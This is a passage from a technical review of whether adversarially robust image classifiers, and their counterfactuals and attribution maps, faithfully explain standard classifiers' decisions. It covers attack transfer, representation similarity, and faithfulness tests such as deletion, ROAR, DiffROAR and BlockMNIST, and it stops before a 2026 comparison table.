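Anything recognisable in the random network's images must have come from the robust classifier or the diffusion model, and nearly all of it disappeared without the projection. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding images that the target classifier doesn't assign to the new class, which would remove every image made for the random network. For ConvNeXt, this filter would not show whether the visible changes caused the new label. Without the projection, ConvNeXt changed its answer for 83% of images, mostly with changes that other classifiers did not recognise as the new class.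 Such faint changes, rather than the visible ones, could still be what flips the label in a projected image.

The target classifier does have some influence, because other classifiers assigned the intended label much more often to images made for ConvNeXt than to those made for the random network. A cone-projected counterfactual is thus a true example of an image that the target classifier labels differently, but it is much weaker evidence that the changes a person can see cause the new label. An experimenter could test this by adding only the visible change to the original photograph, for instance by painting it in by hand, and checking whether the label still flips.

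The distinction matters in medicine, where researchers have used the same technique. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), a standard classifier's gradients were enough to guide the removal of lesions from diseased retinal images, but the lesions they added to healthy images were hardly noticeable. Cone projection produced realistic lesions, and a robust classifier alone did almost as well. A convincing lesion in such an image shows an ophthalmologist what the robust classifier associates with the disease, but the standard classifier may depend on something else.

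### Counterfactuals that need no robust model

Later methods are designed to get information about the class only from the target classifier. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced ACE, which runs an adversarial attack on the target classifier but passes the image through a diffusion model to filter out noise-like changes. ACE is slow, taking 184 seconds for one image, while Farid and colleagues' method took 156 seconds for four on the same graphics card.

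One method uses a diffusion model that can generate images of a named class. The difference between the model's outputs with and without the class name gives a direction for changing the image to look more like that class. The method compares this direction with the target classifier's gradient, patch by patch. It keeps the classifier's gradient where the angle between the two is within about 50° and sets it to zero elsewhere.

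However, the filter has its own bias. The ImageNet version of the method changed the label of 83.1% of images with the filter and 98.4% without it. The filter therefore discarded parts of the gradient that helped to change the decision, because they didn't match the diffusion model's representation of the class. If a standard classifier relies on faint patterns, this method will tend to leave them out of the explanation.

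Farid and colleagues did check some of their explanations against new photographs. A counterfactual for a misclassified young bald eagle gave it a white head, which suggested that the classifier relies on adult plumage to recognize the species. They collected 50 more photographs of such eagles, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the realism of the edited picture, but young eagles also differ from adults in other ways that could explain the errors, such as their mottled bodies.

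### Feature counts in a language model

Robust training may also change how many features a person would have to inspect. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. A language model is a kind of classifier, since it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Elimadi continued training two copies on the same billion tokens, one normally and one with adversarial changes to the vectors that represent the tokens.

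He then trained sparse autoencoders, the dictionary-based tool that Gorton and Lewis had used on image classifiers, for both models. Each dictionary had 12,288 features, of which about 32 were active for a typical token. Some researchers use these features to separate what superposition has mixed together. To estimate how much feature $i$ mattered for a task, Elimadi compared each prompt with a version altered to change the right answer:

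$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial f_{i,t}}\big(f_{i,t}^{\text{clean}} - f_{i,t}^{\text{altered}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $Y$ is the model's score on the task, and $f_{i,t}$ is the feature's value at token $t$. The formula multiplies the change in the feature by the gradient, so it is exact only if the score changes linearly with the feature.

In one task, the models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. The robust and standard models were both over 99% accurate. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total attribution, compared with 343 in the standard model. In the other task, the models had to continue a range of years with a later year, and the counts were 63 for the robust model and 90 for the standard one. The robust model was worse at this task, scoring 0.442 compared with 0.671.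 As Elimadi notes, it may have used fewer features there because it had partly lost the ability to do the task.

The names task is the fairer comparison, and even there the gain is moderate. The robust model had 1,196 features active in the relevant places, compared with 1,612 for the standard model. It needed 23.1% of them, slightly more than the standard model's 21.3%, so its attribution was not more concentrated. A person would still have about a fifth fewer features to look at, because fewer were active to begin with.

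Fewer features did not always mean a simpler mechanism. Elimadi also looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections between a model's components that recover a given share of its performance on the names task. For 70% of the performance, the robust model needed about 1,000 connections and the standard model 512. At 85% they needed the same number, and at 95% the robust model needed 2,000 and the standard model 16,000. Robust training therefore helped only when the explanation had to be nearly complete, and 2,000 connections are still too many for a person to follow. Elimadi counted the features without interpreting them, so the 276 features may be no easier to recognise than the 343.

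## What transfers between models, and whether one model can explain another

Cone projection uses a robust classifier to supply the visible part of a standard classifier's explanation. This only makes sense if the two models have enough in common, and many papers report that robust features "transfer" between models. Researchers use that word for four different things:

- A perturbation designed to fool one network also fools another.
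- Features learned on one task are useful on a new one.
- Networks with different architectures develop similar internal representations.
- An explanation computed from one model is also true of another.

Only the last of these would let a person check a standard model's decision by looking at a robust model's features. Most of the evidence is about the other three, and nearly all of it comes from image classifiers.

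### Perturbations that fool several networks

A targeted attack is designed to make a network misclassify an image as a particular class, such as a photograph of a bird as "truck". It transfers if a second network, which the attacker did not use, also classifies the photograph as "truck". In their work on entanglement, Springer and colleagues argued that targeted attacks made using robust networks should transfer better than those made using standard ones, because robust networks' features respond to larger patterns that other networks also use.

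Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this on ImageNet. They took 1,000 photographs, each from a different class, and gave each one a random target class. They optimised a perturbation for 300 steps against a ResNet50 source network, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. The table shows how often other networks, all with standard training, gave the target class. The columns differ in the $\ell_2$ budget used to train the source.

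| Network attacked | Standard source | Source with ε = 0.1 | Source with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

ViT and CLIP are transformers, which process images quite differently from the convolutional networks in the other rows. CLIP was also trained to match images with short descriptions, not to classify them. Attacks from a slightly robust network still transferred to CLIP fairly often, while attacks from a standard network almost never did.

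Attacks on convolutional networks were most successful when the source model was trained with a budget of about 0.1, and less successful at larger budgets. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many of the non-robust features that standard networks use, so attacks on it don't change those features. This is a problem for explaining a standard model through a robust one, because the models that give the most recognisable images tend to have larger budgets. Engstrom and colleagues, for instance, used a budget of 3 for their inversions.

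Attacks can transfer between models with little similarity, although the researchers interpret a successful transfer as a sign that two networks rely on similar information and use it in the same way. An attacker who knows the weights of the earlier linear model with 150,000 inputs can raise its score by 7.5 with tiny changes to the inputs. If the attacker knows only a second model, whose weights have the same sign as the first model's for 55% of the inputs and the opposite sign for 45%, the attack still raises the first model's score by 0.75. That is almost 40 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size, and could be enough to change the answer if the original image was near the decision boundary.

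In another test, Springer and colleagues perturbed 990 photographs so that the source network represented each one like one of ten target photographs. They then checked whether a second network also represented the two images similarly. With a standard source, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 in VGG16 and 0.07 in ViT. The best slightly robust sources raised these figures to 0.53 and 0.21, but a source trained with a budget of 5 gave only 0.33 and 0.09.

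The paper doesn't report how similar unrelated photographs are, so only the differences between sources are informative. In CLIP, the average similarity was 0.53 even with the standard source, whose attacks hardly ever changed CLIP's answer to the target class. The researchers conclude that the features of slightly robust networks overlap substantially with those of every network they tested. That seems fair for VGG16, but a similarity of 0.21 in ViT supports it only weakly.

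Attack transfer can also measure how similar two models are. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) used it to compare 69 architectures, and found that changing the architecture affected similarity more than changing the random initialisation or the training settings. A robust model with the same architecture as the target is therefore probably a better stand-in than one with a different architecture, though it may still be a poor one.

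### Features that help on new tasks

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on a large dataset for a task with less data. In the simplest version, the researcher leaves the network unchanged and trains a new linear layer, using the activations of the network's penultimate layer as features. Robust networks are less accurate on the original task, so one might expect them to transfer badly.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that robust ImageNet networks often transfer better to new datasets than standard ones. The researchers compared the two on 12 image datasets. They chose the best architecture and perturbation budget for each dataset, then measured accuracy on fresh training runs. When they trained only a new linear layer, the robust network had the higher average accuracy on all 12, though its lead was under 0.3 percentage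 points on three of them. It scored 95.50% on CIFAR-10 and 44.24% on a set of aircraft photographs, compared with 81.29% and 38.52% for the standard network. When they retrained the whole network, the gaps mostly shrank, to about one point on CIFAR-10 and less than a tenth of a point on the aircraft.

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues think the best budget depends on how fine the relevant details are. They imagine a dataset in which one pixel determines the label, with a value of $\delta$ in one class and 0 in the other. A standard network's features could separate the classes however small $\delta$ is. A robust network with a budget larger than $\delta$ has learned to ignore changes of that size, so its features may not separate them. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet size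 turns each pixel into a block of pixels, which makes the difference between classes larger. When they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to CIFAR's resolution and enlarged them again, the effect of the budget became much more similar across datasets.

These results are good evidence that robust features contain general information about images. They are weaker evidence about how a network made any particular decision, because the new linear layer is trained separately and may use different features from the original. A network's "stripes" feature could help a new layer recognise fabrics even if the original layer did not use it to recognise a zebra.

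### Similar representations and the confusion of ears with tails

If robust networks all learned the same features, a researcher could interpret one of them carefully and apply the results to the rest. Testing this requires a measure of how similar two networks' representations are. The most common is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $R$ and $R'$ hold the two networks' activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

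$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F \, \|R'^\top R'\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and it is high when the neurons of one network correlate with those of the other.

CKA can overstate the similarity between networks because different features often occur together. Haydn Jones gives an example in *a better index of similarity*: one network has a neuron that detects cat ears, and another has a neuron that detects cat tails. Suppose each neuron is active for half the images and the two agree on 90% of them. Their correlation is 0.8, and CKA for single neurons is the squared correlation, 0.64. This suggests the networks are fairly similar, even though the neurons detect different features.

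In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) use representation inversion to separate features that usually occur together in photographs, such as a cat's ears and tail. Suppose one network detects only tails and a second has a neuron that detects ears. If a photograph of a toucan is altered until the first network represents it as it does a cat, the toucan should gain a cat's tail, and the second network's ear neuron should stay inactive. Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average similarity between networks, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on images produced by inversion. Similarity on the inverted images rose as the networks became more robust, even between different architectures.

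Jones and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. They also find that a robust network's representations overlap with those of many standard networks, but the overlap is asymmetric. The asymmetry would make sense if a standard network used most of the robust features and some non-robust ones. Both networks would then represent an image that contains only robust features in much the same way, while an image inverted through the standard network would contain patterns that the robust one does not use. In *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest that the features of one slightly robust network may give insight into every standard network trained on the same data. Because of the asymmetry, that insight would cover only the features that both networks share.

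Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, independently proposed the same kind of measure and tested it with four architectures on CIFAR-10. Robust networks with different architectures were very similar to one another, but similarity dropped when one network had standard training and the other adversarial. Explaining a standard model through a robust one relies on this less similar kind of pair.

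### Similar representations, different answers

Jones and colleagues compared representations, but a person checking a classifier cares about its answers. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared both, using four measures of similarity, including CKA, and up to seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10.

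For inverted images, representations became more similar as robustness increased on all three datasets, as Jones and colleagues had found. For ordinary photographs, this happened consistently only on full ImageNet. On the other two datasets, only one of the four measures, the one that compares each image's nearest neighbours, was significantly related to robustness.

As robustness increased, pairs of networks gave the same label to fewer ordinary photographs. Some of this drop is expected, because robust networks make more mistakes and can give different wrong labels. On ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 70% to 78% for the standard networks and from 53% to 70% for the most robust ones. But agreement was also well below the maximum possible at these accuracies. Agreement did rise relative to the range between the minimum and maximum possible, although Klabunde and colleagues note that the minimum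 is unlikely to occur.

They traced the disagreements to the last layer. On three of the four measures, the most robust ImageNet networks had more similar representations for the images they disagreed about than for those they agreed about. The researchers then replaced each network's last layer with a new one, trained for 30 epochs on the finished representation. The networks with new layers were less accurate but agreed more often, except in pairs that included ResNet18. Agreement may have increased because the earlier layers settle late in training, which leaves the original last layer little time to adapt to them.

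Two robust networks could compute the same values for "beak" and "branch" but weigh them differently in the last layer, so a person who used one network's weights to explain the other's decisions would be wrong. The sparse read-outs that Wong and colleagues built avoid this problem only because they report the weights of the layer that makes the decision.

### Images that only one network recognises

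Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) study model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look or sound the same to a person. A model metamer is an input that produces almost the same activations as a natural image or sound at some layer of a network, although the two inputs may be very different. An image made by representation inversion is one example.

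The test is based on the idea that good recognition requires ignoring some differences. People recognise a chair from many angles and in different light, and understand a word from many speakers. If a network learned to ignore the same differences as people, people should recognise its metamers. But many are unrecognisable both to people and to other networks. A network can therefore treat an image as equivalent to a fish for reasons that no person or other model shares.

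Adversarial training reduces the problem. Klabunde and colleagues write in their summary of this work that networks with the same architecture can recognise one another's metamers when these are generated from early layers, and do so better after adversarial training. Early layers are the easy case because they have discarded little of the image, but the decision depends on the last layers.

Klabunde and colleagues also made inverted images from the penultimate layer. In one example, inverting two robust networks with different architectures added the target fish's fins and skin texture to the starting photograph, but not the dark water behind the fish. The researchers infer that both networks rely mainly on the fins and texture. It is encouraging that two independently trained networks led to similar recognisable pictures, but the search finds only an approximate match, so the missing background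 could still have a small influence. Agreement on inverted images rose with robustness, but the networks still differed in their answers.

### How often a robust and a standard model make different decisions

A robust model's explanation can't account for a standard model's decision if the two models decided differently. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happens. It sorts the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by which of two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one robust, classified them correctly. The table gives the results for three $\ell_2$ training budgets.

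| Correct network | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 68.54% | 66.14% | 59.22% |
| Only the standard one | 7.61% | 10.00% | 16.93% |
| Only the robust one | 4.63% | 4.28% | 3.61% |
| Neither | 19.22% | 19.57% | 20.24% |

The two networks must have given different labels to at least 14.28% of the photographs at a budget of 1 and at least 20.54% at a budget of 3. The true rates are probably higher, since both networks can be wrong about a photograph and still give it different labels.

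The robust network's map would be especially misleading on the 4.28% of photographs that the standard network gets wrong and the robust one gets right. The map may well highlight the correct object in these photographs. A person who sees a bird clearly outlined then has less reason to suspect the standard network's label, although this is one of the errors that the check was supposed to catch.

Zhang and colleagues propose that "natural jammers" cause many of these errors. These are non-robust patterns in unaltered photographs that push the standard network away from the correct label. To test this, they removed fine detail from the images with a low-pass filter. At one setting, the standard network's accuracy on the 4.28% rose from 0% to 31.8%. A stronger filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that only the standard network had classified correctly. They conclude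 that fine detail misleads the network on the first group of photographs and helps it classify the second.

The results would look partly like this even without jammers. The researchers chose the first group for the standard network's mistakes, so any change that disturbs its answers can only raise its accuracy there from 0%, and can only lower it from 100% in the other group. Another of their experiments suggests that many of these images are close calls. When they cropped 2% from the edges of every photograph and enlarged the rest, 738 of the 2,140 images in the first group left it, and 873 others joined. The standard network was also only moderately confident in its mistakes, with an average probability of 0.52 for its chosen class. A useful control would apply the same filter to photographs that one standard network gets wrong and another gets right.

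In a second test, Zhang and colleagues grafted the fine detail of one photograph onto another. They combined the two images by frequency:

$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M \odot \mathcal{F}(x_c) + (1 - M) \odot \mathcal{F}(x_j)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, and $M$ keeps only the coarse ones. The hybrid combines the coarse part of a photograph $x_c$ that both networks classified correctly with the fine part of a photograph $x_j$ that only the robust network classified correctly. The standard network gave the hybrid the same wrong label it had given $x_j$ in only 0.17% of pairs. When both parts came from the same misclassified photograph, the recombined image kept its wrong label 99.9% of the time.

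They infer that a jammer works only when its fine detail lines up with the shapes in its own photograph. The experiment does show that the fine detail doesn't produce the wrong label in every image. But it also replaced the coarse content with that of an image that was easy for both networks to classify, and a weak pattern might fail there even if alignment didn't matter. Shifting the original photograph's fine detail by a few pixels, while leaving its coarse content in place, would test the explanation more directly.

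Whatever the cause, the errors are specific to the models. For each architecture, Zhang and colleagues found the photographs that only the robust network got right, then compared these groups. The images shared by two groups typically made up less than 15% of the two groups' combined images. For groups of equal size, that is at most about a quarter of each group. So a list of misleading images made with one pair of networks is a poor guide to another pair.

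### Training a network to reproduce a robust model's maps

Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, built the borrowing into the training. They trained a robust network $f'$ with the same architecture as the classifier $f$, and used SmoothGrad to produce an attribution map $g(f', x)$ for each image. They then gave $f$ an additional branch, called an explainer, which turns the activations $h$ of the last convolutional layer into a map $E(h)$. Training minimised

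$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, \|E(h) - g(f', x)\|_2$$

so that the classifier learned the labels while the explainer learned to copy the robust network's maps. At the end, a user gets a label and a map from a single pass through the network, in 9 milliseconds in their test.

The researchers tested the maps with ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a removal test like ROAD that also trains a new network on the altered images before measuring the fall in accuracy. With 80% of the pixels replaced on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 80.04% for the standard network's own gradient maps, 63.74% for the robust network's maps and 54.92% for the explainer's. When the explainer learned from a standard network's maps instead, accuracy was 81.47%, about the same as for randomly chosen pixels.

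Zeng and colleagues conclude that a robust network can explain its standard counterpart more faithfully than the standard network's own gradient does. But the robust network's map doesn't depend on the standard network, so the map and its ROAR score would be the same even if the standard network had learned nothing.

ROAR can't detect this because it tests a newly trained network. Suppose that two pixels each determine the label perfectly, and the classifier uses only the first. A faithful map marks the first pixel. When that pixel is removed, a new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so the faithful map looks useless. A map that marks both pixels scores much better, although the classifier doesn't use one of them. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels hold information about the class that the rest of the image lacks.

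The explainer depends partly on the classifier, since it reads the classifier's activations. When the researchers replaced the weights of the classifier's last block with random numbers, the map changed visibly. A faithful map must change in this way, but the explainer is still trained to reproduce the robust network's map. If it learned to do this perfectly, every map would be the robust network's, and the explainer would use the classifier's activations only to predict it. Better training therefore makes the map less informative about how the classifier made its own decision.

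The Barlow method, which Singla and colleagues published in 2021, uses a robust model in a more limited way. It uses the robust model's features to describe the images on which another classifier often fails. For example, the classifier might mislabel birds more often when the robust model's "branch" feature is weak. This is a claim about error rates that anyone can check on new photographs, and it can be true even if the classifier has no branch feature itself. However, it doesn't identify the cause of the errors, since birds without branches may be in flight, and the classifier may be failing because of motion blur.

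### What agreement leaves open

When several independently trained networks respond to the same pattern, the pattern is probably in the data and probably predicts the label. It may still be spurious, because networks trained on the same photographs can all learn the same misleading background. Agreement on labels is also weak evidence of how much any one network relies on the pattern.

The two linear classifiers on Gaussian data give the same answer for about 92% of inputs, although only the standard one uses the 400 faint pixels. Someone who used the robust classifier's map to explain the standard one would find that the map fitted almost every answer, and would have no reason to suspect that it left out those pixels.

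## Whether attribution maps of robust models are more faithful

A robust model's map is a poor guide to a standard model's decisions, but it might still describe its own model better than a standard model's map describes the standard model. Several groups have measured this, and most report that robust models' maps do better on at least some tests. The scores are hard to interpret because robust models differ from standard ones in confidence, accuracy and response to missing pixels.

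### Ways of measuring faithfulness

Researchers cannot directly compare a network's attribution map with its reasons, so they use indirect tests. These tests are not equivalent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes in its survey of the field, so a map can pass one and fail another.

In a deletion test, the experimenter blanks out pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. A faithful map should have a low score, because removing important pixels should quickly lower the probability. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels with the highest attribution first, so a faithful map should have a high score.

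Both tests give the network images with pixels removed. It was not trained on such images, so it may fail because of the holes rather than because it relied on the missing pixels. ROAR avoids this problem by retraining the network on the altered images, but then it no longer tests the original network. ROAD keeps the original network and replaces each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on the surrounding pixels.

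In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check, similar to the one Zeng and colleagues ran on their explainer. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones to see whether the network's maps change. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reports that plain gradients pass this check, while Integrated Gradients and several other methods meant to improve on them fail it on images. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the object's outline can appear in the map even when the weights are random. Passing the check is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still describe them wrongly.

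Localisation scores compare the map with a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the Pointing Game, a map passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. Weakly supervised localisation (WSL) draws a second box around the high-scoring region and requires the overlap of the two boxes to be more than half of the total area they cover. As with the bounding-box scores of Wang and colleagues, a faithful map scores badly if the network used the background.

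### A deletion test worked by hand

Suppose a classifier looks at four pixels, each with the value 1, and the probability of "bird" is the logistic function of $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$. The fourth pixel has no effect. A correct map ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4. A second classifier uses the same formula with every weight halved. It labels every image as the first does and weighs the pixels in the same proportions, so the same ranking is correct for it too. The table shows the probability of "bird" as the experimenter sets the pixels to zero in that order.

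| Pixels removed | None | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Second classifier (half weights) | 0.953 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If we join the points with straight lines and take the total width as 1, the deletion scores are 0.733 for the first classifier and 0.667 for the second. The second classifier's map therefore looks more faithful, although both maps are exactly right. On insertion, the first classifier's map looks more faithful, with a score of 0.923 against 0.855.

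The difference comes entirely from confidence, and it can hide an error. If the second classifier's map wrongly ranked pixel 2 above pixel 1, its deletion score would be 0.682, which is still better than the score of the first classifier's correct map.

### Nine attribution methods on twelve networks

The same pattern appears in real networks. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) tested nine attribution methods on ImageNet networks with five convolutional architectures, each in a standard and a robust version. It also included two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which uses both clean and attacked images. The main comparison used 2,000 photographs per architecture that both versions labelled correctly, each with one marked object that covered no more than half of the image.

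Robust networks had better deletion scores than standard networks for all three families of attribution method, but worse insertion scores. Averaged over eight methods, ResNet-50's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.108 with standard training and 0.057 with robust training, and its insertion score (higher is better) was 0.727 and 0.496 respectively. The standard network's average confidence was 0.89 and the robust one's was 0.56. Across networks, mean confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the deletion score. For a photograph of a pay phone, two versions of GoogLeNet produced similar-looking maps, yet the robust version scored better on deletion and the standard one on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare models with different confidence levels.

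The AdvProp networks serve as a control because they were trained on attacked images but did not become less confident. Their average confidence was 0.90 and 0.91, about the same as the standard network's. They did not have the large advantage in deletion, as their scores of 0.121 and 0.112 were slightly worse than the standard network's 0.108.

Localisation doesn't depend on confidence in this way. The table gives the percentage of correct maps for the standard and robust ResNet-50.

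| Method | Pointing Game, standard | Pointing Game, robust | WSL, standard | WSL, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 64.50 | 86.15 | 36.45 | 54.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.30 | 86.65 | 40.55 | 51.35 |
| SHAP (gradient version) | 74.05 | 87.35 | 36.25 | 52.15 |
| CAM | 92.00 | 91.95 | 65.80 | 67.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.95 | 91.95 | 66.10 | 67.15 |
| RISE | 93.20 | 92.05 | 52.60 | 65.75 |
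| LIME | 81.05 | 78.80 | 45.50 | 46.95 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.70 | 63.95 | 33.45 | 30.85 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.25 | 90.15 | 58.00 | 57.90 |

CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, scales the last activation maps by the weights of the final layer. The last four methods alter the image and observe the output. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image, and the two methods with "Perturbation" in their names search for the mask that changes the output most.

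The gains are large for the three gradient-based methods and mostly absent elsewhere. Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference between standard and robust networks for CAM-based or perturbation-based methods as groups, but their figures include exceptions in both directions. RISE scored 4 to 18 points higher on WSL with the robust version of each of the five architectures. In AlexNet, the oldest architecture, robust training lowered the WSL scores of Integrated Gradients and SHAP by about seven points each. Perturbation-based methods also did better with standard networks on a random sample of photographs that included ones the networks got wrong.

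Grad-CAM found the object equally often in the standard and robust versions of ResNet-50. This suggests that both networks respond to the same region, rather than the robust one responding more to the object, and that robust training mainly removes the scattered fine detail that a coarse heat map blurs away. Someone who only wants to know roughly which region a network responded to can therefore use Grad-CAM on the standard network and keep its higher accuracy. The heat map won't show whether the standard network responded to the shape of the object or to a faint pattern on top of it.

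### Keeping the highest-scoring pixels and retraining

Shah and colleagues tested a common assumption about gradients, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their test, DiffROAR, extends ROAR by comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

To compute the first term, they kept only the $k$ per cent of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, set the rest to zero, trained a new network on the resulting images and measured its accuracy on test images treated in the same way. For the second term, they kept the $k$ per cent with the smallest gradients. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that a new network is more accurate when trained and tested on the pixels ranked lowest by the map than on those ranked highest.

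Each score is an average of five runs. On photographs of house numbers, a simple fully connected network with standard training had positive scores at every value of $k$ below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the same kind of network did no better than a random ranking. The standard ResNets did worst, with negative scores on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below 40%. The robust networks scored above zero at every $k$ below 100% on house numbers and clothing, and clearly better than the standard ResNets on the other two datasets. On house numbers, robust networks had an advantage of roughly 10 to 30 points when 10% of the pixels were kept. Larger perturbation budgets raised scores on all four datasets.

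A gradient can describe its classifier correctly and still have a negative DiffROAR score. Suppose a linear classifier has two independent pixels. The first has class means of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best weights are proportional to the mean divided by the variance, which gives 2 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so the gradient ranks the first pixel higher. But a new classifier with only the first pixel is right 57.9% of the time, and one with only the second is right 84.1% of the time, so DiffROAR is about −26 points. Robust training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 reduces the first weight to zero, which changes DiffROAR to +26 points, even though both gradients describe their own classifiers exactly.

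Still, a person who measures importance by the size of the gradient would misread the standard classifier here, because the second pixel supplies 96% of the classifier's average score for the correct class. Robust training makes this reading more accurate by changing the classifier until the pixels with large gradients are also the informative ones. This change is easy to confuse with a more accurate explanation of a fixed classifier.

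Retraining adds another problem, because the shape of the mask can reveal the class. If a robust model's map traces a bird, the remaining pixels form the outline of a bird, and a new network could recognise this outline whatever values the pixels have. Shah and colleagues also ran the test without retraining. The results were less consistent across architectures but similar, so leakage through the mask probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

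### Gradients that mark the wrong half of the image

Shah and colleagues then built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where in each image the information about the class was. Each image has two blocks, placed one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes.

Standard and robust networks all reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the whole pattern block to zero hardly ever changed a prediction, which confirms that the networks relied on the digit. But the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks, trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 2 and 4, highlighted only the digit.

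The researchers call this "feature leakage", meaning that the map for one image marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. To test this hypothesis, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit, as predicted.

They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified case. Each input has $d$ blocks, and one block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal $y u$, where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1) and $u$ is a fixed vector. All the blocks contain a little noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The gradient correctly excludes the blocks that never contain the signal, but it doesn't show which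 of the others contains it in a given input.

The case with ten blocks of one number each and no noise shows how robust training can prevent leakage. A standard classifier can add up the first five numbers:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The classifier's gradient is 1 for all five numbers, wherever the signal is. An adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.35 can lower every number by 0.35, which changes the score of a positive example from 1 to −0.75. A classifier can resist this attack by applying soft thresholding to each number before adding them, so that values between −0.35 and 0.35 count as zero. The attacked example then scores 0.3 and keeps its correct label. The four empty positions fall in the range that counts as zero, so the gradient is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. Shah and colleagues found gradient maps like this when they trained a network against attacks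 of size 0.35.

BlockMNIST is the best evidence in favour of robust models' maps, because the design of the data determines the correct answer and a direct test confirms it. The standard network's gradient still correctly measures sensitivity, since the network's score would change if someone drew faint traces of a digit in the other block. But it misleads people who want to know what the network used in the actual image. In the ten-number example, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline would show this without robust training, because it gives the empty positions no attribution. It may not work on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains a pattern instead of zeros.

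*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defines an attribution method as locally qualitatively faithful if a positive score for an input component means that slightly increasing it raises the class probability, and a negative score means that slightly increasing it lowers that probability. The gradient of the class probability meets this definition for every differentiable classifier, so robust training cannot make gradients more faithful in this sense. It can only change how far from the image they remain a good guide to the class probability, and how well they match what people take them to mean.

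### Sparsity, removal and stability in a 2026 comparison

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on three measures. From each dataset, they used 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal attribution and close to 1 when a single pixel has all of it. For ROAD, they reported the average drop in the model's output as they removed the most important pixels, so higher is better. The last two columns give relative output stability (ROS), for which lower is better. ImageNette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

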